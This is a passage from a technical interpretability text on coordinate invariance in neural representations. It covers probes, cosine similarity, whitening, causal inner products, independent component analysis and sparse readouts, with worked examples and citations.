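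Standardizing the activations before applying a squared-norm penalty, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did, still leaves the probe dependent on the choice of coordinates. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the effect of its units, but rotating the activations before that step can now change the result. Penalizing the variance of the scores, wᵀΣw, would remove the effects of both units and rotation, because this variance is the same in all coordinate systems.

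Changing coordinates can have little effect on a retrained probe's performance in practice. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, retrained probes on a small language model, Pythia-70M, after each of 20 random changes of coordinates. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Linear probes averaged 0.969, with a standard deviation across coordinate systems of only 0.0008. But they had first reduced the activations to 29 coordinates. With a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions, the penalty would affect the learned probe much more.

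### Does a probe have to be weak?

Penalties are one way to weaken a probe, and many researchers want weak probes because a strong one may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by assigning every word in the vocabulary a random tag. A probe can predict these tags only by memorizing which word has which tag. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe identified real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's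 selectivity was 5.4 points higher.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that if probing estimates how much information the activations carry about a property, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. They then show that the activations carry exactly as much information about the property as the sentence itself, as long as different sentences get different activations. *Pareto Probing* (2020) accepts that accuracy alone reveals something only about the sentence, and proposes trading off accuracy against the probe's complexity. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes instead to define ease of extraction by the complexity of the task.

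The two sides' methods are more similar than their disagreement suggests. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) show that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and the corresponding controls of Pimentel and colleagues have the same error up to irrelevant terms and mostly select the same probes. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as the check on high accuracy.

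The information in a layer survives every invertible map, including nonlinear ones, so measuring it can't distinguish a late layer from the raw text. Linear readability survives fewer maps, since distorting each coordinate nonlinearly can destroy it, but it does show something about how the layer arranges its information. A useful probe therefore has to give up some invariance, but it gives up too much if its result depends on coordinate choices that the network leaves arbitrary.

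Only some ways of weakening a probe depend on the coordinates. Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity by limiting the rank of the weight matrix, which limits how many independent directions the probe can read. A linear probe of rank 10 kept 97.0% accuracy and reached a selectivity of 33.0. If the probe's weight matrix is W, changing coordinates by an invertible matrix A turns it into WA⁻¹, which has the same rank, so the limit allows the same probes in every coordinate system. Some weight decay settings also raised selectivity, but weight decay penalizes the squared norm of the weights, so how much it weakens a probe depends on the coordinates.

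### Polynomial probes

Lee and Kondor ask which families of probes are both limited and stable under changes of coordinates. Each probe is a continuous function that assigns one score to each activation vector. They require that adding or rescaling probes gives another probe in the family, that a finite number of probes generate the whole family in this way, and that any affine change of coordinates leaves the family unchanged. They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, the families that meet these conditions are exactly the sets of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes with a constant term.

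One-dimensional examples show why other functions fail. A family that contains max(0, h) must also contain max(0, h − t) for every t, and no finite set of functions spans all of these. Shifting sines and exponentials avoids this problem, but rescaling h produces infinitely many new functions. By contrast, shifting h² gives h² + 2th + t², which is still a polynomial of degree 2.

Limited probes other than polynomials can also be stable under a change of coordinates. For example, networks with one hidden layer of ten units are stable because their first layer can absorb any affine map. But they fail the theorem's requirement about addition, since the sum of two such networks may need 20 units. The probe that Lee and Kondor recommend, which multiplies two linear scores and adds a linear term, also fails this requirement.

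That product probe did well at detecting whether a subject and a verb agree in number, a task that calls for multiplication. If singular is −1 and plural is 1, the two agree when their product is positive. The researchers applied 30 linear probes for grammatical properties to each word and trained a second probe on the 60 resulting scores. Across three Pythia models, a linear second probe reached an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.755, and the product probe scored 16.8 to 20.0 points higher. An unrestricted quadratic probe gained less because it fitted its training pairs almost perfectly and generalized worse.

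However, the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the model had never processed them together. The experiment shows that grammatical number can be read at each word and that the second probe can multiply. It is not evidence that the network computes agreement by multiplying.

### Moving probes between models

The scores from a set of linear probes depend on only part of the activation space. If 11 probes read a layer with 3,584 dimensions, moving an activation in any direction perpendicular to all 11 weight vectors changes none of their scores. Treating activations that differ only in this way as the same leaves at most 11 dimensions. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models' linear probes can produce the same set of scores on the inputs, an invertible linear map relates the parts of the models' activation spaces that affect those scores, even if the models have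 different widths.

They used this idea to move safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples from Mistral. They trained 11 probes on Qwen, ran both models on about 21,000 texts, and fitted a linear map from Mistral's activations to the visible part of Qwen's. They then applied the Qwen probes to the mapped activations. For comparison, they used labels to train a classifier on the words and word pairs in the texts, without access to either model. All figures are AUROC.

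| Concept | Probe on Qwen-7B | Moved to Mistral-7B | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.834 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.903 |
| Moderation labels | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.874 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | not tested |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.981 |

Moving the probes to a Qwen network with random weights gave 0.51 to 0.63, so most of the success depends on what Mistral learned. The theorem doesn't guarantee that success, because probes on the two models may not be able to produce the same scores. The monitor for jailbreaking, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, lost most of its value when moved. The word classifier did better on both jailbreaking and moderation.

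The jailbreaking monitor improved to 0.922 on Mistral when Lee and Kondor removed the jailbreaking probe from the set and kept only the part of its weights that the other ten probes could express. They attribute the improvement to correlations between jailbreaking and concepts such as toxicity. The discarded part of the weights, which was specific to jailbreaking, apparently transferred badly.

The map also depends on the texts used to fit it. When the researchers fitted the map between Qwen-7B and the smaller Qwen-3B on film reviews alone, sentiment transferred at 0.966 but toxicity at only 0.596. Film reviews presumably vary little along the directions the toxicity probe uses, so they don't determine the map well there, much as activations on a line don't fully determine a probe's weights.

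As a warning sign for a concept outside the original set of probes, Lee and Kondor offer the share of its weight vector's squared length that lies within the span of the existing probes' weights. Across 18 concepts, 11 of them in the set, this share correlated with AUROC at 0.80 on Mistral. But it depends on lengths and right angles between readouts, which an invertible map can change. For the readouts (1, 0) and (0, 1) the share is zero, but after the shear turns them into (1, −1) and (0, 1) it is one half. The only part of this measure that stays the same in all coordinates is whether the new weights lie entirely within the span.

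## When angles and lengths carry meaning

The angle between two activation vectors depends on the choice of inner product, a rule that turns a pair of vectors into a number. The usual choice is the dot product, u·v. Any other inner product has the form uᵀGv, where G is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, and defines its own lengths, √(uᵀGu), and angles. When coordinates change from h to Ah, the dot product of u and v becomes uᵀAᵀAv, so measuring ordinary angles in the new coordinates is the same as measuring angles with G = AᵀA in the old ones.

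If A can be any invertible matrix, no choice of G gives inner products that every A preserves. Doubling every coordinate, for example, multiplies all inner products by four. Doubling leaves cosines unchanged, but other invertible matrices can turn any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees into any other in that range, because they can send any two vectors on different lines to any other such pair. Angles are meaningful only if training or the architecture restricts A to rotations, or if the researcher can justify a particular inner product.

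### What rotations preserve

An orthogonal map has AᵀA = I, so it preserves every dot product, and so also lengths, angles, distances and each point's nearest neighbours. The covariance matrix changes from Σ to AΣAᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, so the directions of greatest variance transform with the data and keep their ranking by variance.

Shifts preserve the distances between points but can change the angle between two points as seen from the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8. Angles between differences of points don't change. Adding the same vector to every unembedding never changes a probability, so the model's probabilities don't determine the angles between unembeddings.

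Single neurons lose their meaning even under rotations. Suppose one neuron is active for French text and another for the past tense. After a 45-degree rotation, each neuron responds to both, but the directions for French and the past tense remain at right angles. Someone who knows the representation only up to rotation can report the right angle but can't identify either neuron as the one for French.

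### How a penalty can leave only rotations

In factored models, training can reduce the freedom in the representation from any invertible map to rotations. A recommender system might store a vector for each user as a row of a matrix U and a vector for each film as a row of V, and predict all the ratings as UVᵀ. Replacing U with UA and V with VA⁻ᵀ leaves UVᵀ unchanged for any invertible A. If training also minimizes the sum of all squared entries, ‖U‖² + ‖V‖², A is restricted to rotations.

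Suppose there is one user, one film and one coordinate, and the product of the user's and film's values has to be 6. The sum of their squares is 37 for (1, 6), 13 for (2, 3), and 12 for (√6, √6), which is the minimum. Only the sign remains free, because (−√6, −√6) has the same product and the same sum of squares.

With more coordinates, write P = AAᵀ. The penalty after the change is

tr(UᵀU P) + tr(VᵀV P⁻¹)

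where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Move P slightly away from the identity, to I + S for a small symmetric S. Then P⁻¹ is about I − S, and the penalty changes by about tr((UᵀU − VᵀV)S). At a minimum this must be zero for every S, so

UᵀU = VᵀV

The factors are then balanced, meaning that the sum of squares of each coordinate and the sum of products of each pair of coordinates are each the same over users as over films.

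Suppose UA and VA⁻ᵀ are balanced too. Call the common matrix K = UᵀU = VᵀV and assume it is invertible. Balance of the new pair requires AᵀKA = A⁻¹KA⁻ᵀ. Multiplying by A on the left and Aᵀ on the right gives PKP = K, and hence

(K^½ P K^½)² = K²

A positive definite matrix has only one positive definite square root, so K^½PK^½ = K and therefore P = I. Since P = AAᵀ, A is orthogonal. Balanced solutions with the same predictions therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they all give the same cosines.

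Penalizing one factor more heavily than the other only changes the scale of one set of vectors relative to the other, which doesn't affect cosines. But the argument holds only with a penalty on both factors. A language model's final embedding is the output of a deep network, and weight decay, the usual penalty, acts on the network's weights instead of the embedding, so the exact result doesn't apply to language models.

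### Cosine similarity of embeddings

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) compares two penalties for a model of this kind. One penalizes the squared entries of a product of the factors, and the other penalizes the squared entries of the user and item embeddings separately. The separate penalties give balance, which makes the cosines unique. The penalty on the product has the same value for all factorizations with the same product. The paper discusses the freedom to rescale each coordinate, but the same reasoning allows a transformation by any invertible matrix.

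Suppose two items have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. Multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3. All predictions stay the same, but the items are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. Dividing the items' first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the users' by 3 instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

Steck and colleagues prove that when the embeddings have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes all the items orthogonal to each other. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and learned embeddings with 50 coordinates. Three reasonable rescalings of one trained model produced visibly different patterns of item similarity, and the model with separate penalties produced a fourth.

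They cite experiments in which the product penalty predicted held-out data better than the penalty that fixes the cosines. They also leave open whether the unique cosines measure similarity well. One alternative they suggest is to compare users by their predicted ratings, which are the same in every factorization.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training objective is at fault, and proposes keeping every item embedding at length 1 during training. Normalizing afterwards is too late because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed the directions. The distinction is sensible, but the proof that the constraint removes all rescalings has a gap. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 moves two items from (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has changed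 from 0 to 0.5.

Adding items leaves fewer possible changes of coordinates, since each item adds an equation that a change must satisfy. If only the items have fixed length, ruling out every linear change in k coordinates that alters lengths or angles takes at least k(k + 1)/2 items. For 50 coordinates, that is 1,275 items, more than the simulation had. Fixing the length of the vectors on both sides, as the image-and-text model CLIP does, adds further equations.

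### How far cosines move in trained networks

The classifiers that Cain altered had no such constraint. As in the digits network, Cain inserted an invertible matrix and its inverse into a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs, and again no prediction changed. Cosines changed by 0.05 on average, less than half as much as for the digits, but the lists of ten nearest neighbours changed about as much as they had for the digits, with a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.72. Small changes are enough to reorder neighbours when many points have similar cosines.

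Cain then varied the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its least. At a condition number of 1, the matrix is a rotation, perhaps with a uniform rescaling, and neither the cosines nor the neighbours changed. At 20, the cosines changed by 0.08 on average, and the nearest neighbour was a different image in 37% of cases. Between seven and eight of the ten nearest neighbours stayed the same.

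Raw cosines in language models can be misleading for other reasons too. For example, a few coordinates with very large values can dominate them. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, that cosines in BERT understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements.

### Whitening

Cain recommends using either quantities that no linear change affects or a standard coordinate system, such as the one whitening gives. Whitening replaces each activation h with w = Σ^(−½)(h − μ), where μ is the mean activation and Σ the covariance, so the new activations have mean zero and identity covariance.

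Suppose an equivalent network has activations Ah + t, so that its covariance is Σ′ = AΣAᵀ. Its whitened activations are w′ = Qw, with Q = Σ′^(−½)AΣ^½. Then

QQᵀ = Σ′^(−½) AΣAᵀ Σ′^(−½) = I

so Q is orthogonal. Whitened activations from the two networks have the same lengths and angles, provided that both networks process the same inputs. In the original coordinates, this amounts to using the inner product uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

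Whitening makes angles and lengths depend on those inputs. If both coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, the displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. On a different set of texts, the first coordinate might have variance 4, and the cosine would become −0.6 even though the network is the same. Whitening can also change cosines more than Cain's inserted matrices did. The covariance eigenvalues for the digits network ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so the whitening matrix has a condition number of about 49.

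With few points, whitening erases the geometry entirely. Whitening any three points in a plane with their own covariance always produces an equilateral triangle, as long as the points don't lie on a line. This is because an affine map can turn any triangle into any other, and whitening gives all triangles related this way the same result up to rotation. In general, whitening d + 1 points in d dimensions places them all at equal distances from each other.

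Whitening a sample with its own covariance affects lengths even in larger samples, though more subtly. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the average squared length is then exactly d for any data, so finding this value is not evidence about the embeddings. The lengths also vary less than they should. For 5,000 points from a normal distribution in 768 dimensions, their standard deviation was 0.649, whereas whitening with the true covariance would give 0.707.

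### An inner product from the vocabulary

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines an inner product based on what angles should mean. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product makes the directions for any two separable concepts orthogonal.

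The directions here are differences of unembeddings, such as g("queen") − g("king"), so they are readouts. If concepts W and Z are separable and have directions γ_W and γ_Z, then γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0, where M is the matrix of the causal inner product. Adding Mγ_W to an embedding therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but leaves the log-odds for Z unchanged. A causal inner product thus gives a consistent way to turn readouts into displacements, which coordinates alone can't provide.

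To estimate M, Park and colleagues assume that knowing one concept's value for a randomly chosen token gives little information about a separable one. If a token is French, for example, that says little about whether it refers to a woman. More exactly, they assume that the scores (Mγ_W)·g and (Mγ_Z)·g are uncorrelated when g is the unembedding of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. If d mutually separable concepts have directions that form a basis, with these directions as the columns of a matrix C, then

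M⁻¹ = CCᵀ and Cᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ C = D

where D is diagonal with positive entries. Orthogonality gives d(d − 1)/2 equations for the d(d + 1)/2 free entries of M, so d numbers remain free. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing D and set it to the identity, which gives M = Cov(g)⁻¹. This amounts to whitening the unembeddings, with every token counted equally however rare it is. Other choices of D keep the right angles between these d concepts but can change the angles between other directions, including those of related concepts.

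They tested the estimate on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, but related ones, such as different verb forms, were not. The ordinary dot product also did surprisingly well. It failed most clearly on the difference between common and uncommon words, which had high cosines with many concepts that should be separable from it. In Gemma-2B, a newer model, the causal inner product still captured the semantic structure, but the dot product didn't.

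Training on probabilities doesn't single out the dot product, so its success in LLaMA-2 needs another explanation. Park and colleagues suggest that initialization or training favours unembeddings with about equal variance in every direction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) instead points to the alignment between embeddings and unembeddings. For a single concept, the displacement and the unembedding difference tend to be long and point the same way. To fit the training distribution, the dot product of one concept's displacement with an unrelated concept's unembedding difference must often be small, so the unembedding differences of unrelated concepts also end up nearly orthogonal.

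In another experiment, Park and colleagues added Cov(g)⁻¹γ_W for gender to the embedding of texts such as "Long live the". As they added more of it, "queen" became the most likely next token, while the log-odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed. This is weaker independent support than it seems, because the vector is added to the last embedding and so changes those log-odds by the chosen strength times γ_WᵀCov(g)⁻¹(g("King") − g("king")). That expression is the inner product between gender and capitalization, which the first test had already measured.

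Later papers have also adopted the causal inner product, including *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026). *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found that features learned from unembeddings without whitening had no coherent meaning.

### Would nonsense concepts be orthogonal too?

Park et al. (2025) extended the method to hierarchies in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, using over 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. They predicted, for example, that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal".

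In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the code on cases where such geometry should mean nothing. They found the same orthogonality among five made-up categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, and again when they replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones. Words for joy also scored around zero on the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to score below zero.

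Part of their explanation is whitening. Imagine a vocabulary with no more tokens than dimensions, and whiten without subtracting the mean. The token vectors then become exactly orthogonal, with equal lengths, which we can set to 1. Declare tokens a, b and c to be "bleggs", and let the vector for blegg be their average, m = (a + b + c)/3. Then m·(a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, which is the predicted relation, although the category is meaningless. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum instead of the average, which gives −2, but their point stands.)

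Real vocabularies are larger than the embedding, so the relation is no longer exact. High dimension explains the rest, because the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Garg and colleagues add a reason that applies to meaningful features, which is that different features must be approximately orthogonal if they are linearly readable and both their vectors and their probes have lengths near 1.

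If nearly everything is orthogonal, the informative cosines are the large ones. The 2023 study found blocks of these among related concepts, but shared words could explain some of them. For example, the differences "adds" − "add" and "adding" − "add" both contain "add". Even if the three words had independent random vectors of equal length in many dimensions, the cosine between these differences would be about 0.5. Testing whether shared words explain the blocks would require using concept pairs with no words in common, or repeating the calculation on random unembeddings.

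A commenter on the critique questioned whether its experiments address the original claim, since "mammal" is clearly not orthogonal to "animal" in the original plot. The claim concerns a difference of vectors, so it is more specific than a claim that all concepts are orthogonal. But the blegg example also satisfies this more specific relation. Yao and colleagues recast the dispute as one about which inner product supports the orthogonality claim. This clarifies what a claim must specify, but a result is still uninformative if random unembeddings reproduce it.

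Two later tests give the causal inner product little support. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tried to carry concept directions from one language to another by whitening with the unembedding covariance and then fitting a rotation. As a control, they kept the covariance's eigenvalues but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real covariance beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases and the randomized one in 51.0%. The covariance's own eigenvectors evidently didn't help with this task, though it doesn't test orthogonality itself.

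In the other test, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) applied the estimator for hierarchies to mathematical structures such as groups and rings, where definitions determine which concept includes which. The predicted orthogonality did not hold. The names of these concepts often span several tokens, unlike the words in the original studies, so the estimator may not extend to them.

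Park's group has moved to a different geometry. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that the natural geometry measures how the output distribution changes. For a small displacement v, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions is about ½vᵀCov_x(g)v, where Cov_x weights each token by its probability after text x. The causal inner product, carried over to displacements, uses the same formula but weights all tokens equally. The two therefore agree, up to scale, only where the model assigns every token the same probability. Each gives the same lengths and angles in every equivalent set of coordinates, but under the newer one the angle between two displacements can vary with the text.

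### Evidence that an angle belongs to the model

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so two unrelated vectors could easily give a cosine of 0.02, such as one measured between the directions for truthfulness and politeness. A cosine of 0.4 would need an explanation, but word statistics in the texts the vectors came from might provide it. Gangloff found that vectors for mathematical concepts reflect how close the concepts are in a graph of definitions. Word statistics from the same texts reflected this closeness at least as well, and once Gangloff removed what those statistics explained, the vectors no longer reflected it.

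Even when an angle passes these controls, a report of it still needs to state where in the model it was measured and with which inner product. Inside attention heads, for example, linear changes to the queries and keys can alter angles without changing the model's function. At the final embedding, models with equal output probabilities can still differ by a general linear transformation, so the ordinary dot product needs some other justification. If the inner product comes from the data or the vocabulary, one can test the angle by inserting a random invertible matrix, compensating in the weights, and repeating the whole analysis. If the angle changes, some step depends on the old coordinates. Acharya and colleagues included such a step when they added a small multiple of the identity to their covariance, a common way to stabilize its inverse.

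Even then, the angle could be an accident of one training run. We still need evidence, as Yao and colleagues also say, that the same angle appears in models trained from different seeds when it is measured with the same texts and procedure. Untrained networks and made-up concepts should not reproduce it. A rotation aligned the two copies of Pythia-160M compared earlier almost as well as the best linear map did, which gives some reason for optimism. But that comparison covers whole representations, so the angle between two particular concepts could still differ.

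## Freedom up to reordering and rescaling of coordinates

A rotation can mix what any two neurons respond to, so individual coordinates are meaningful only if something distinguishes one set of axes from all its rotations. The distribution of the activations can do this, and so can an objective that favours sparse activations or sparse weights.

### What a rotation cannot hide

If two independent sources are both Gaussian (normally distributed) with mean 0 and variance 1, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation leaves that distance unchanged, so the rotated coordinates have the same joint distribution as the original ones and are also independent. Such data therefore contain no information about the original axes, as Hyvärinen and Oja (1999) explain in their tutorial *Independent Component Analysis*.

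Now let each source be uniform, so that the points fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation, the square stands on one corner. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because when the first takes its largest value, the second has to be 0.

For Laplace sources, we can calculate how much a rotation changes. For a variable y with mean 0, the excess kurtosis is

kurt(y) = E(y⁴) − 3E(y²)²

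where E stands for the average. It is 0 for a Gaussian variable and 3 for a Laplace variable with variance 1. The excess kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their excess kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its excess kurtosis by c⁴. The mixture y = s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ of two independent Laplace sources therefore has

kurt(y) = 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

At 45 degrees both fourth powers are 1/4, so the excess kurtosis is 1.5, half its original value. It reaches 3 only when y is one of the sources or its negative. An analyst can therefore recover the sources without knowing how they were mixed, by whitening the data and then finding the directions with the highest kurtosis.

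### The theorem of independent component analysis

The general result goes back to Comon's *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994). Let x = As, where A is a fixed invertible matrix and the entries of s are independent, with at most one Gaussian. If x = A′s′ for another such pair, then A′ has the same columns as A, up to order and scale, and s′ has the same entries as s, up to the same reordering and the inverse scaling.

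The proof uses Darmois and Skitovich's theorem that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. The entries of s′ are independent weighted sums of the entries of s, so a non-Gaussian source can appear in only one entry of s′. A lone Gaussian source can't appear in two entries either, since it would be the only source they share and would make them correlated. Each source therefore has its own entry. The argument fails with two Gaussian sources, because once they have equal variance, one can rotate them into each other without changing the other sources.

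Suppose the final embeddings of two equivalent language models are invertible mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian factors. Independent component analysis (ICA) then recovers the same coordinates from both models, up to order and scale, even though an arbitrary invertible matrix relates the embeddings. But the analyst has to compute these coordinates from the embeddings. The models' own embedding entries could be any invertible mixture of the factors, because the theorem doesn't constrain which mixture training produces.

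A network may also represent more factors than it has coordinates. Comon's condition doesn't cover that case, but *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives a condition that does.

The theorem doesn't need full independence. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, prove that it is usually enough if knowing one source never changes the expected value of another. Two sources could then tend to be large together, as long as neither helps to predict the other's sign. This isn't enough for points spread evenly over a disc, which meet the condition and aren't Gaussian, because every rotation leaves the disc unchanged. One way to exclude such cases is to require that at most one source has an average cube of zero. The condition on expected values can't be much weaker. Ribot and colleagues show that if even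 one source's expected value may depend on one other source, no single order of cumulants (the family of statistics that includes variance and excess kurtosis) generally determines A.

### Unequal variances

Variance can identify the axes of even Gaussian sources if the mixing is a rotation and the variances all differ. If two uncorrelated sources have variances 4 and 1, a 45-degree rotation gives both coordinates a variance of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5. Only the original axes, perhaps reordered or reversed, bring the covariance back to zero. If both variances were 1, the covariance would be zero at every angle.

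Principal component analysis finds uncorrelated directions and orders them by variance. It leaves only their signs undetermined when the variances differ, but if several directions have the same variance, any rotation among them is equally good. Whitening removes the differences in variance by making all the variances equal. An unknown general linear map also makes these differences unusable, since it can change the variances.

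A network's units need not align with the axes, even when the data distinguish those axes. Kanavati and colleagues point to the linear autoencoder, which compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Minimizing the reconstruction error makes the narrow layer keep the directions with the most variance, but its units can be any invertible mixture of those directions unless the loss also rewards alignment with the axes.

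### Sparse activations and sparse readouts

A sparsity penalty on the sum of absolute values can distinguish some axes from others. The vector (1, 0) has a sum of 1, but a 45-degree rotation turns it into (0.71, 0.71), which has a sum of 1.41. The penalty for this vector is therefore lower with the original axes, but for a vector that starts at (0.71, 0.71) it is lower with the rotated ones. The penalty selects axes only if many vectors lie close to the same few directions. It can't select axes for a round Gaussian cloud, because the average sum is the same at every angle.

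Sparsity can also apply to readouts. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) study an encoder that serves many tasks, each with its own linear readout. They assume that each task depends on only a few of the true factors f(x). For example, one task might need an object's size and colour, and another its size and orientation. If the tasks are varied enough, a perfect fit to their labels determines the learned representation f̂(x) up to an invertible matrix L, by much the same argument as for output probabilities. Then f(x) = Lf̂(x), so a task whose true readout is the row vector w has the learned readout wL.

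A further constraint is that no learned readout can use more coordinates than the true one. Suppose there are two factors, with one task that depends only on the first and another that depends only on the second. The first task's readout (a, 0) becomes (aL₁₁, aL₁₂), so the first row of L can have only one nonzero entry. The second task's readout (0, b) limits the second row in the same way. Because L is invertible, the two nonzero entries are in different columns, so L only reorders and rescales the coordinates.

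When each task uses several factors, a mixed representation can meet the requirement by accident. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example with three tasks whose true readouts are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Multiplying each readout by the matrix L with rows (3, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 1) gives the learned readouts (2, 0, 2), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 4). Each still uses two coordinates, although every learned coordinate mixes all three factors. The zeros come from exact cancellations. A task with the true readout (1, 2, 0) would expose the mixing, because its learned readout, (1, 1, 5), uses all three coordinates.

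The theorem therefore assumes infinitely many tasks, with weights varied enough that exact cancellations have probability zero. For any two factors, some task must use the first without the second, and another must use the second without the first. The factors must vary in all dimensions, the readouts must span all dimensions, and the distribution of labels must determine the scores that produce it. A softmax meets the last condition only after one logit is fixed. Unlike ICA, the theorem does not require the factors to be independent or even uncorrelated.

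The condition on pairs of factors is easy to meet if each task's factors are chosen at random. Lachapelle and colleagues derive a bound showing that, with six factors each used by half of the tasks, the chance that 30 tasks violate the condition is at most about 0.5%. But real tasks might all depend on the same two factors, and then those factors are not guaranteed to end up in separate coordinates.

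### Testing sparse readouts

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the idea on 3D Shapes, the set of rendered scenes with six known factors. Each task had 50 images, and each image's label was a weighted sum of factors chosen at random for that task, plus noise. Penalizing the number of nonzero weights makes training intractable, so they penalized the weights' absolute values instead. They also had to normalize the encoder's output, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by making its activations larger and its readout weights smaller.

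Each representation's score was the highest mean absolute correlation achievable by pairing each learned coordinate with one true factor. Sparse readouts scored high even when the factors were strongly correlated. A squared-norm penalty followed by ICA did well with uncorrelated factors but much worse with strongly correlated ones, as expected, since ICA assumes independence. Except under very strong penalties, all the methods found the factors up to a linear map, so their scores differed because they chose different axes.

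The score is lenient when factors are correlated. If two factors have a correlation of 0.9, their equal mixture correlates with each of them at 0.97. The comparison with ICA is still informative because both methods were evaluated with the same score.

The score remained reasonably high even when the tasks always used the factors in fixed pairs, which violates the theorem's condition. When every task used all six factors with normally distributed weights, sparse readouts did worse than the squared-norm penalty. But when the weights came from a Laplace distribution, sparse readouts worked almost as well as with true sparsity, although no weight was exactly zero. The method seems to need only that most factors matter little to most tasks.

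Choosing the strength of the penalty is harder outside a simulation. Lachapelle and colleagues could compare settings using the true factors, which nobody has for a language model. Held-out accuracy doesn't show which setting is best, because a mixed representation can predict the labels as well as one that separates the factors.

The choice of axes also affects how many examples a sparse readout needs to learn a new task. In another simulation, only 5 of 100 factors affected the label. With 25 examples, a sparse regression on the true factors explained more than half of the variance in new labels, but one on randomly rotated factors explained almost none. The regression on the true factors reached its best performance with 50 examples, while the one on the rotated factors needed 150. The rotation made no difference when the regression used a squared-norm penalty instead.

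### Which claims about single coordinates survive

If the coordinates can only be reordered and rescaled, a single coordinate can represent a factor. "One unit tracks temperature and no other factor" is then a claim about the model, because it is true of every equivalent version or of none. The same is true of the claim that a unit is zero on a certain input, provided the permitted changes don't include shifts.

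The claim that unit 7 tracks temperature depends on how the units are numbered, because unit 12 could track it in an equivalent version of the representation. Rescaling can also flip a unit's sign, so that the inputs that activated it most strongly now activate it least. Researchers often label units by their top examples, so they should also check the bottom examples unless the architecture fixes the sign. ReLU units, for example, allow only positive rescaling.

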